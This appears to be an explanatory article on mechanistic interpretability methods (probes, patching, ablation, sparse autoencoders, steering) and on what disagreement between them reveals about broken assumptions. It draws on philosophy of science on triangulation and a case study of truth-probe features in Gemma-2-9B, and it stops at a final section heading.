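# Using disagreement between interpretability methods to find broken assumptions

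## What probes, patching and dictionary features measure and assume

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network by training classifiers on them (probes), overwriting some of them and observing how the output changes (patching and ablation), and breaking them down into a long list of component directions (sparse autoencoders). These methods often give conflicting results on what looks like one question, such as where a language model stores a fact or whether it represents a request as harmful.

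Each interpretability tool gives a right answer only if certain assumptions hold. When two tools should agree but don't, at least one of those assumptions has failed, which the researcher would not have learned from either tool alone. Whether two tools should agree depends on what each one measures, which is less obvious than their names suggest.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has a running vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running vector is the residual stream, and the vector at one layer and one position for a given input is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a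 survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_k (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1, …, ℓ

Here h_0 encodes the token itself, attention blocks (Attn) bring in information from other positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLP) transform each position on its own. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

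Since the residual stream is a sum, a natural guess is that each concept adds its own direction to it. This guess, called the linear representation hypothesis, combines two claims: that the projection of h onto a direction measures how strongly a concept is present, and that adding the direction to h changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, but enough counterexamples that they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law. Nothing in the architecture singles out the stream's individual coordinates, so a concept's direction can point anywhere and researchers have to find it from data.

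### Probes

A linear probe is the simplest way to find one. The researcher collects activations from labelled texts, say positive and negative film reviews, and fits a weight vector w so that the score

w·h + b

is high for one label and low for the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who want researchers to state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, use the example of a probe that predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. What follows is that an outside classifier can extract sentiment from layer 12. It does not follow that the model itself does so, because the information may sit there as a by-product of something else that the model needs.

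Probes can predict a property even when the network has learned nothing about it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a probe on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The probe predicted sentiment from 300 film-review sentences with non-trivial accuracy on held-out data. Random weights scramble the information about a sentence's words without erasing it, so a trained classifier can use what remains.

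### Patching

Activation patching uses two prompts, a source and a base. For example, the source could be a sentence about Mary and John visiting a store that breaks off at "Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 small completes it with "John". The base is the same sentence with John giving the apple, so the right completion is "Mary". A researcher runs the model on the source and saves the activation, h_source, at some layer and position. The researcher then runs the model on the base, replaces the activation at the same site, h_base, with h_source, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The researcher measures the change in the logit difference, logit("John") − logit("Mary"). If it shifts towards "John", the patched site carried information about who was giving the apple. Copying the entire vector in this way is called whole-state patching, and it involves no learning.

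To compare sites, researchers often rescale the result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the usual formula, with g for the logit difference, "clean" for the run that supplies the activation and "corrupted" for the run that receives it:

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

Suppose g is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.5 after the patch. Recovery is then 4.5/6, or 0.75. The paper also clips the score between 0 and 1, which suits its statistics but would hide cases where a patch pushes g past its clean value.

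Logit difference has advantages over probability as a metric for patching. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), note that most patching effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and flatten them elsewhere. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), add that subtracting one name's logit from the other's controls for components that raise both, and that probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

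The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. For example, if either of two attention heads can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one may bring the answer back, but corrupting one may change nothing.

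A subspace patch is more selective. The researcher picks a few directions, stacks them as the orthonormal columns of a matrix P, and computes

h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Makelov and colleagues explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that PPᵀ in the formula projects onto the chosen subspace, so the patch replaces that part of the base activation and keeps the rest. When P spans the whole space, this is the same as whole-state patching. When P spans a smaller subspace, the patched vector mixes activations from two inputs and may be off-distribution, meaning that no ordinary input would produce it.

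### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns P rather than leaving the choice to the researcher. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. A toy network from the original DAS paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), shows why the basis matters. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees into two hidden neurons, adds the neurons' values together and subtracts 1.8. A positive result means "true".

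The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If the first neuron held the first input, copying that neuron's value from the source to the base should flip the output to "true". The base has hidden values −0.34 and 0.94, and the source has 0.60 in the first neuron, so the patched output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". If the hidden layer is rotated back by 20 degrees before patching, the first coordinate equals the first input. The patch then yields (1, 1), and the output is 0.08, which is "true". The network does store its two inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with the neurons, so a researcher who looked only at neurons would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

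In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS searches for it by gradient descent. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what the model computes, and the search adjusts the rotation so that patched outputs match the hypothesis's predictions as often as possible. This search makes the method powerful, but it is also a weakness, because it optimises the same number that the researcher later reports as evidence. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), an audit of unstated assumptions in the field's papers, lists the assumption at risk here, which is that the search finds a genuine alignment and not a statistical artefact.

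Even a perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% agreement on a language task with a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the subspace contained two separate representations of word identity and no representation of entailment itself.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of importing one from a chosen source prompt. Since a network cannot run with a hole in it, the researcher has to put something in the component's place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write A(x) for the component's value on input x and define the common choices as follows:

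- Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random.

All of these remove the component's information about x. But the replacement may also cause a separate problem, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The replacement can lead later layers to treat x as a different input, or it can conflict with the rest of the activation in a way that never occurred in training. A drop in performance combines the two effects.

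Zero is the most suspect replacement value, because all components write to the same residual stream and later ones have adapted to what earlier ones usually write. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the standard intuition that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones off-distribution, while using the mean preserves the information common to all inputs. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library, treats zero ablation as off-distribution by construction. The mean can also be off-distribution. If a component's values fall into two clusters, their average lies in the gap between them, at a value no input produces.

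### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe or a DAS run starts from a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations and looks for whatever directions they are made of. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation as

h = Σ f_i d_i + error

The d_i are directions in a learned dictionary, which usually has several times more directions than h has coordinates. The strengths f_i depend on the input, and most are zero on any given token. A dictionary feature is one direction together with its strength. The error is the part of h that the SAE does not reconstruct.

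Training minimises ‖h − Σ f_i d_i‖² + λ Σ |f_i|, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. Barez and colleagues explain that the penalty stands in for a count of active features, because a count provides no useful gradient for training. They add that researchers usually fix every d_i to length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions. After training, a person or another model reads the texts on which each feature is strongest and names it.

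The SAE gives a sparse description that reconstructs the activations well. Joshi and colleagues point out that different sparse dictionaries can reach similar values of the training objective, so a low loss does not show that the features are the units the model itself uses. A concept may also lie partly in the reconstruction error, and a researcher who reads only the features will miss that part. Removing feature i should mean computing h − f_i d_i, which leaves the error in place. Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature would remove the error too.

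Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, and measures how behaviour changes with α. The direction may come from a probe, from the difference between two groups' average activations, or from an SAE dictionary. Adding v may reliably make a model refuse requests, but this doesn't show that the model uses v when it refuses without steering.

### Estimands and the causal ladder

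In statistics, an estimand is the quantity a method is meant to estimate. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort the estimands of interpretability research into association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their running example is refusal.

On the rung of association, a researcher uses a probe to test whether activations predict refusal, that is, whether the probability of refusal given the activations h differs from the overall probability. A positive result means that refusal is decodable at this layer, but it doesn't establish whether the layer produces refusal.

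Patching, ablation and steering are on the rung of intervention. The researcher sets h to some value and measures how the rate of refusal changes. A change shows that the edit affects refusal on the prompts tested, but not that h is the only mechanism behind refusal, since there may be others. The edit may also have a different effect on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

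The counterfactual rung concerns a single case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt that worked. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching does not reach this rung because it lacks a causal model of what stays fixed. That seems too strict for a deterministic network, where anyone can rerun the same prompt with one vector changed and observe the result. Their argument is stronger when the counterfactual is about a concept, such as "had the model recognised the request as harmful", because nobody knows exactly which change in the vector would correspond to that.

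Observational evidence does not settle what an intervention would do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a version of this for activations in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. The activations from all the prompts in a study vary along some directions and not others. A second network could give the same output on every prompt but react differently to a push along a direction in which the activations never vary. Every probe, correlation and class average would be the same for both networks, yet steering along that direction would have different effects. So unless the average edit is a combination of differences between observed activations, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

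The proof covers only observation. A researcher with access to the network can compute the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, which determines the effect of a small edit. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with probes on four pairs of models and SAEs. Among single features whose removal had some effect, gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases and probes in 17–35%. Their groups of comparable prompts had at most eleven prompts each, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the variation they had observed. More prompts would narrow that gap.

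It would not make the two quantities equal. Guo and colleagues decompose the difference exactly into three terms, each of which describes a familiar problem. The output may be nonlinear, so that its slope across prompts is not its slope at any one prompt. The direction that a probe reads may correlate with other directions that actually affect the output. And the size of an edit may correlate across prompts with the model's sensitivity to it, as happens when a researcher ablates a rarely active feature.

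The wording of papers often hides these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half used language that readers can take as a stronger causal claim than the method supports, such as "encodes" or "the circuit". This figure is rough because language models did most of the coding, their agreement with one another was moderate, and the share ranges from 47% to 54% depending on how conventional phrases are treated. Still, if one team uses "encodes" to mean that information is decodable and another uses it to mean that the information has a causal effect, their claims can contradict each other even though they measured different things.

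### What each tool assumes

The table lists what each tool estimates and the assumptions behind its usual interpretation. Several of these assumptions are forms of linearity or locality. Linearity means either that a concept corresponds to a direction or that small effects add up to the whole effect. Locality means that a concept or computation sits in a small, identifiable part of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that these parts are single neurons, attention heads or layers, since individual neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations may span several layers.

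| Tool | What it estimates | What the usual interpretation assumes | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | How well w·h predicts a concept | Linearity; decodable information is information the model uses | High accuracy, but changing h along w leaves the output alone |
| Whole-state patching | Change in logit difference when one site takes its activation from another input | Locality; the imported activation fits the rest of the run | Patches at several distant sites each restore the answer |
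| Subspace patching and DAS | Change in output when only the part of h inside a subspace comes from another input | Linearity; locality; the mixed activation is a natural one; the search found something the network uses | The subspace moves the output more than the whole state does |
| Ablation | Change in output when a component takes a zero, average or resampled value | Natural replacement values; no other component takes over | The ranking of components depends on the replacement value |
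| SAE feature | Strength of one dictionary direction in a sparse reconstruction | Linearity; small reconstruction error; the dictionary matches the model's own units | A probe on h finds a concept that no feature tracks |
| Steering | Change in output as α grows in h + αv | Linearity; the edited activation stays close to natural ones | The effect reverses or breaks down as α grows |

### Three kinds of disagreement

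García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, write about causal inference in general and not about AI, but their way of splitting up a disagreement carries over. Let θ be the quantity a researcher wants to know, θ_j the quantity that method j gives when its assumptions hold, and ψ_j what method j in fact converges to with unlimited data. Then

ψ_j − θ = (ψ_j − θ_j) + (θ_j − θ)

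The term (ψ_j − θ_j) is the error from broken assumptions, and (θ_j − θ) is the gap between what the method targets and what the researcher wants to know. Limited data adds noise. Two methods can therefore disagree because an assumption is false, because their targets differ, or because at least one is noisy.

Noise is the easiest explanation for a disagreement to check. The right test uses the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, not whether their error bars overlap. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and the errors of two methods run on the same prompts tend to be positively correlated. If each estimate has a standard error of 5 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. A gap of 6 points is then unlikely to be chance, even though the error bars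 overlap.

The most common apparent conflict occurs when methods measure different things. For example, a probe finds sentiment at layer 12, but steering along the probe's direction does nothing. Both results can be correct, since one concerns prediction and the other the effect of an edit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made as a failure in its own right. The conflict becomes informative when someone assumes that the model uses what a probe can decode, because the two results together are evidence against that assumption rather than against either measurement.

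Different results from zero and mean ablation are a borderline case of disagreement. Strictly, the two are different edits with different effects, so a result from one can't contradict a result from the other. But researchers use both to measure how important a component is, and for that purpose the results should at least roughly agree.

If two methods estimate the same quantity and their results differ by more than noise, the remaining explanation is a broken assumption. Suppose a researcher uses the gradient to estimate the effect of removing a feature, then removes the feature on the same prompts and measures the effect directly. If the results differ, the output does not change in proportion to the edit, so the assumption of linearity has failed. The failed assumption is easy to identify here because the direct measurement is the quantity that the gradient was used to estimate. In most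 conflicts, neither method measures that quantity directly, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which assumption failed.

A broken assumption can also cause disagreement that looks like noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws attention to overdetermination, where several separate pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour. Suppose one team patches an attention head, sees the answer return and names that head as the mechanism, and another team does the same with a different head. Neither team has made a measurement error, and testing more prompts will not resolve their disagreement. Both wrongly assumed locality, in this case that only one place in the model could produce the behaviour.

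## Whether a conflict tells more than an agreement

Two methods must give nearly equal results if they estimate the same quantity, all their assumptions hold, and noise is small. A large gap therefore shows that at least one of these conditions is false. Because this is a deduction, a researcher can make it while knowing almost nothing else about the network.

Agreement between two methods can make their assumptions more probable, but it can't prove them true the way a conflict can prove that at least one is false. Two methods agree when all their assumptions hold, but they also agree when a shared fault leads both to the same wrong answer, or when two separate faults happen to have the same effect.

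A conflict also has a limit, because it shows that something is false but not what. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, only together with assumptions about instruments and conditions, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is false.

A rough calculation shows that a conflict alone reveals little about any one assumption. Suppose two methods rest on ten independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold. All ten hold with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so at least one was probably false before the researcher compared any results. Learning that at least one is false raises the probability that a particular one is false from 10% to only 15%. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, uses the same formula to argue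 against long chains of reasoning. If each of m steps has a probability p₀ of error, the chain is sound with probability (1 − p₀)^m.

To find the false assumption, the researcher needs a further test that changes only one assumption. Wimsatt cites the philosopher Clark Glymour's warning that scientists can easily blame the wrong hypothesis for a bad result. Glymour recommends using varied evidence, so that different calculations of the same quantity depend on different hypotheses.

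It is hard to change only one thing at a time. Suppose a gradient estimate and zero ablation give different effects for an attention head. Either the output is nonlinear, or zero is a value that later layers never receive in ordinary use. Using the mean instead of zero doesn't isolate the second possibility, because the mean is usually closer to the head's original value, and a linear estimate would be more accurate for the smaller edit alone. A fairer test would use a resampled value about as far from the original as zero is, and recompute the gradient estimate for that edit.

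### A worked example

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model uses a certain concept, and two independent methods for checking each give the right answer 80% of the time. If the model uses the concept, both results are positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it doesn't, both are positive with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two positive results therefore raise the probability that the model uses the concept to 0.64/0.68, or 94%. If the results differ, the probability stays at 50% because the methods are equally accurate.

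The conflict makes it certain that at least one of the methods is wrong. Before the comparison, the chance of this was 36% (1 − 0.64). Agreement would have lowered it to 6%.

The two methods might also share a fault that makes both results positive whether or not the model uses the concept. For example, both might use the same prompts, in which some other property always accompanies the concept. With a 20% chance of such a fault, two positive results have probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.712 if the model uses the concept and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.232 if it doesn't, so they raise the probability that it does only to 75%. They also make the shared fault more likely. A conflict rules this fault out, because the fault would have made both results positive.

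| Results | Model uses the concept (no shared fault possible) | Model uses the concept (20% chance of shared fault) | Shared fault is present (20% beforehand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 94% | 75% | 42% |
| Both negative | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| One of each | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In this example, a conflict is mainly informative about the methods, and an agreement about the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures, in bits, how far evidence shifts a set of probabilities. Without the shared fault, a conflict shifts beliefs about which methods are right by 1.6 bits and beliefs about the model by 0 bits. An agreement shifts them by 0.6 and 0.7 bits, respectively.

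The result depends on the question having only two answers. Suppose instead that two methods are used to find which of 32 layers stores a fact, and that each picks the right layer 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong layer at random. The methods now disagree in 63% of cases. When they disagree, each method's layer has a 38% chance of being right, and there is a 24% chance that both are wrong. If they agree, the chosen layer is about 99% likely to be correct. Agreement can therefore be more informative than conflict for questions about location, provided that the methods don't favour the same wrong layers.

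Wimsatt's remedy for fragile chains of reasoning is to use several independent routes to the same result. If each route fails with probability p₀, all m routes fail together with probability p₀^m, which is 4% for two methods that are each wrong 20% of the time. But this calculation treats one working route as enough for success. In the two-answer example, exactly one method is right in 32% of cases, and the two results don't show which one.

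### When methods share their errors

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 is valid only if the two methods' errors are independent: given the truth, whether one method is right must not change the probability that the other is. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, make this the central condition for triangulation, the practice of checking one phenomenon with several methods.

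They add that two methods can be independent for one question and not for another. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygenation in the brain, while magnetoencephalography tracks the tiny currents between neurons. The two are fairly independent as evidence about which brain area is active, but much less so as evidence about what the area does, because using either one for that requires assuming that mental functions have specific locations. A linear probe and a sparse autoencoder can share an assumption in a similar way, since both look for directions. If a model stores a concept along a curve, both may fail to find it, and their agreement that the concept is absent would be a shared error.

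Methods that seem different can also fail for the same reason. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) argue that a difference in methods' materials, assumptions or theories is not enough to justify relying on their agreement. For example, suppose a researcher trains a linear probe and a nonlinear one on the same labelled sentences, and the true sentences happen to be longer than the false ones. The probes make different assumptions about how the network stores truth, but both may learn to detect length.

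*Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) describes a historical case in which several ways of preparing samples for electron microscopy all showed the mesosome, a supposed structure in bacteria that biologists now regard as an artefact. Historians dispute the details, but nobody could have found the error by counting the methods that agreed.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni reject the view of some philosophers that agreement between methods has no value of its own. They attribute to Robert Hudson the argument that one reliable method makes the others unnecessary, while a collection of unreliable ones provides no support, and they reply that reliability comes in degrees. The worked example supports their reply, since one method gives 80% confidence and two independent methods that agree give 94%. Kuorikoski and Marchionni also warn against counting an agreement twice, by using it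 as evidence that the methods are reliable and then using that added trust in the methods to raise confidence in the result again.

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) apply these ideas to explanations of AI models. They treat agreement between explanation methods as a good criterion for trust but require each method to be stable on its own first, because all the methods may agree and still be wrong. This requirement would catch a method that gives inconsistent explanations in closely related cases, but not a consistent bias that several stable methods share, such as the one towards sentence length.

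### What to conclude from discordant evidence

Psychologists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) asked researchers to measure several traits with several methods and compare all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should correlate, and more strongly than measures of different traits do.

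Real data often failed this test. In one 1930s dataset on schoolchildren, peers' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings depended more on the method than on the trait. A researcher who saw only the 0.74 correlation might have concluded that courtesy and honesty go together.

Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for two methods that fail to agree:

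- Neither method measures the trait adequately.
- One of the methods measures something else.
- The trait is not a single thing, and each method picks up a different tendency.

The last of these matters most for interpretability because it concerns the object of study rather than the instruments. If a probe and a patching experiment disagree about where a model represents truth, the reason may be that the model has no single representation of truth. Linearity and locality are also assumptions about the network as much as about the methods. A conflict becomes a finding about the model once a researcher traces it to one of these assumptions. Campbell and Fiske noted that when tests fail to converge, researchers may develop better concepts rather than just discard a test.

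Stegenga is more pessimistic. He argues that evidence from several methods is usually discordant and that philosophers miss this because they study famous successes. The discordance may be inconsistency, where one experiment supports a claim and another supports its denial, or what he calls incongruity, where the results are in such different terms that it is unclear whether they conflict.

Stegenga's example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians favoured the view that it spreads by contact, since outbreaks rarely had the dispersed pattern of an airborne disease and staff seldom caught it unless they had cared closely for a patient. Many virologists thought it could be airborne, citing mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Stegenga concludes that the advice to seek agreement is "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence created the problem.

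Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept part of this. If scientists can judge how reliable each method is, they can weigh the evidence, but they should be no more confident in their conclusion than in those weights. If they can't, the only rational conclusion is that "something is amiss", and they should suspend judgement on the hypothesis. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, replies to Stegenga that agreement still has a role as an aim of inquiry.

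Stegenga's criticism is right about what to believe until a conflict is resolved. In the worked example, two conflicting results leave the researcher at 50%, the same as with no evidence. The criticism has less force against using conflicts to find faults. Interpretability researchers can run two methods on the same network with the same prompts and repeat the run with one setting changed, whereas epidemiologists can't rerun an influenza outbreak with smaller droplets. Incongruity is still a problem, because a probe's accuracy and a change in logits are different quantities.

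The philosopher Jonah Schupbach more directly challenges the idea that agreement rules nothing out. In his account, which Harris (2025) sets out in *Robustness Reexamined*, agreement supports a hypothesis by eliminating its rivals. In 1827 Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving erratically in water. Einstein later attributed the motion to collisions with water molecules, but one rival explanation was a sexual drive inherent in pollen. Inorganic particles should also move if Einstein was right, but not if the rival explanation was. They moved, which eliminated the rival. Schupbach scores how well a hypothesis explains a result by comparing p, the probability of the hypothesis if the result occurs, with q, its probability if the result doesn't occur. The score is (p − q)/(p + q), which runs from −1 to 1. A new method adds useful diversity if, given the earlier results, the target hypothesis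 would score near 1 for explaining a positive result and the rival would score near 1 for explaining a negative one.

Agreement between two methods rules out a rival explanation if the researcher picks the second method so that the rival predicts a conflict. Suppose a probe finds sentiment at some layer, and the rival explanation is that this information is a by-product that the model doesn't use. Removing the probe's direction from the activations should change the output if the model uses that direction, and leave the output unchanged if the rival is correct. But this approach only rules out explanations that somebody has thought of, whereas an unexpected conflict can expose a fault that nobody suspected.

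Researchers should compare very different methods when they want to confirm a result, but methods that differ in only one respect when they want to find a broken assumption. Kuorikoski and Marchionni note that using another kind of pollen would control only for errors specific to one kind, which makes agreement weak evidence. When results disagree, however, changing one aspect at a time is more informative than changing everything, because it locates the source of the error.

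Harris accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like those on Brownian motion but doubts that it extends to agreement between models. If two epidemiological models both predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease, the fact that it really would does not by itself explain why they agree. The explanation must also include that both models are adequate for the question, and not by luck. Harris argues that Schupbach's account fails for a large class of cases in which the models make incompatible assumptions about their target. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, similarly holds that agreement between models confirms nothing about the world unless their results are somehow linked to empirical evidence.

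Some interpretability methods, such as patching and ablation, are experiments on the network itself, while others fit a model to it. A sparse autoencoder is a fitted model of the network's activations, so when the same feature appears in two autoencoders, we still need evidence connecting it to the network. Testing the feature by ablation would provide some of that evidence.

### The disagreement problem in feature attribution

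AI researchers have already debated conflicting methods in feature attribution, which divides the credit for a single prediction among the parts of the input. A feature here is a word, a pixel or a table column, not a direction in an SAE's dictionary. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets.

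The methods often disagreed. For a neural network trained on seven features from criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings on multiple defendants. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels.

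Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed consistently on the defendant data across all the models and measures. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the input, so the two were likely to agree whether or not gradients are a good guide to what the model uses.

Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often run into disagreements between explanation methods. In a separate study of how people resolve them, 86% of responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that the person did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective. If this training makes the model simpler, the new agreement reflects a real change. If it only teaches the model to produce matching explanations, the cause of the disagreement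 remains and is harder to notice.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, object that most of these disagreements say little about the model. They argue that every attribution method depends on choices that users rarely see. Four of them determine whether two methods are comparable:

- The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent.
- The baseline is the input that serves as the point of comparison.
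- The path is the route from the baseline to the actual input.
- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs the method tries.

According to Sarpong and Commey, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share all four choices. Otherwise it reflects differences in those choices. Their survey doesn't cover mechanistic interpretability, but the objection applies there too, since a probe and a patching experiment have even less in common than two attribution methods do.

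One of their own examples suggests that the principle is too strict. In it, a model with one input computes f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), and two methods explain its output at x = 1 against a baseline of 0. Multiplying the gradient at x = 1 by the input gives 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 1, gives 0.993, the whole change in the output. The two methods evaluate the gradient in different places, so under the principle their conflict reflects that choice. But the two numbers would be equal if f were linear, so the gap also proves that the model itself is not linear between 0 and 1.

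The principle works better for another of Sarpong and Commey's cases. Shapley values, a method from game theory, require a rule for handling absent features. One rule replaces them with reference values, and another averages over inputs that share the features still present. They note that the two rules agree only when the input features are independent of one another. A gap between the results is then evidence of correlation in the data, which the researcher could have found without examining the model.

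If a claim about the model implies that two methods must agree, a conflict larger than noise refutes that claim, even when the methods have different definitions. Without such a claim, the conflict shows only that the methods measure different things.

Sarpong and Commey's practical advice is sound under either condition. Before reporting a disagreement, a researcher should check that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, compare the methods' value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error against a run that uses more compute. A probe and a patch would fail the first check because a probe doesn't explain the model's output, but a conflict between them still counts against any claim that the model uses whatever the probe can decode.

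## A truth probe whose strongest features barely change the model's answer

A linear probe can separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and a sparse autoencoder can break the probe's direction into dictionary features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model relies on the features most aligned with the probe when it answers. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google. Removing the 16 features most aligned with a truth probe changed about 6% of the model's answers, while removing a different set of 16, which they chose with the same probe but another rule, changed nearly 18%.

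The model had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements on six topics, such as cities, inventors and Spanish translations, and to negated versions of them. It was prompted to answer incorrectly. The activations come from layer 20 at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Tiwari and colleagues took the probe, a truth direction, from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues and refitted it to these activations. It has an AUROC of 0.98, meaning a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

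### Two rankings of the same features

The probe's score is w·h, and the SAE writes h as Σ f_i d_i plus an error. Leaving out constants, this gives

w·h = Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·error

Tiwari and colleagues drop the last term and write w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i). Each feature contributes its strength, f_i, times w·d_i, which measures how closely its direction lines up with the probe's. Their first ranking orders the SAE's 16,384 features by |w·d_i| alone, which they call probe alignment.

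The second ranking uses the model's answer margin, M = logit("True") − logit("False"), instead of the probe. It orders features by the average size of ∂M/∂f_i over the statements. This gradient estimates how much the margin would change if feature f_i became slightly stronger or weaker.

The two rankings had little in common. Only 2 features appeared in the top 16 of both, 12 in the top 100 and 22 in the top 200, and the rank correlation was 0.10. The overlap in the top 200 was still far above chance, since two random sets of 200 features would share 2.4 on average.

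### Flip rates after ablation

Tiwari and colleagues then compared three groups of features of equal size. The shared group contains features near the top of both rankings. The probe-only group contains the features with the highest probe alignment, except those near the top of the gradient ranking. The third group contains randomly chosen features. For each group, they subtracted Σ f_i d_i from the activation and counted how often the answer flipped.

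Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score by 24%, while removing the shared ones shifted it by only 5%.

The gap between the shared and probe-only groups is smaller in the more careful comparisons. Over five random resamples with 23 features per group, the flip rates averaged 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features. When the rankings came from one half of the statements and the flip rates from the other half, the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%. With 800 statements in each half, the standard error of that difference is at most about 1.5 points, so the 3.7-point gap is probably real. The effect also varied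 by topic. In a balanced sample, removing shared features flipped 24% of answers about translations but no answers in two of the twelve statement sets.

The next table compares sets of 16 features with the removal of the entire probe direction, averaged over five resamples.

| What was removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | 100%, by construction |
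| Activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 5% |
| Top 16 by probe alignment | 6.1% | 16% |
| Top 16 by gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

### Which assumption failed

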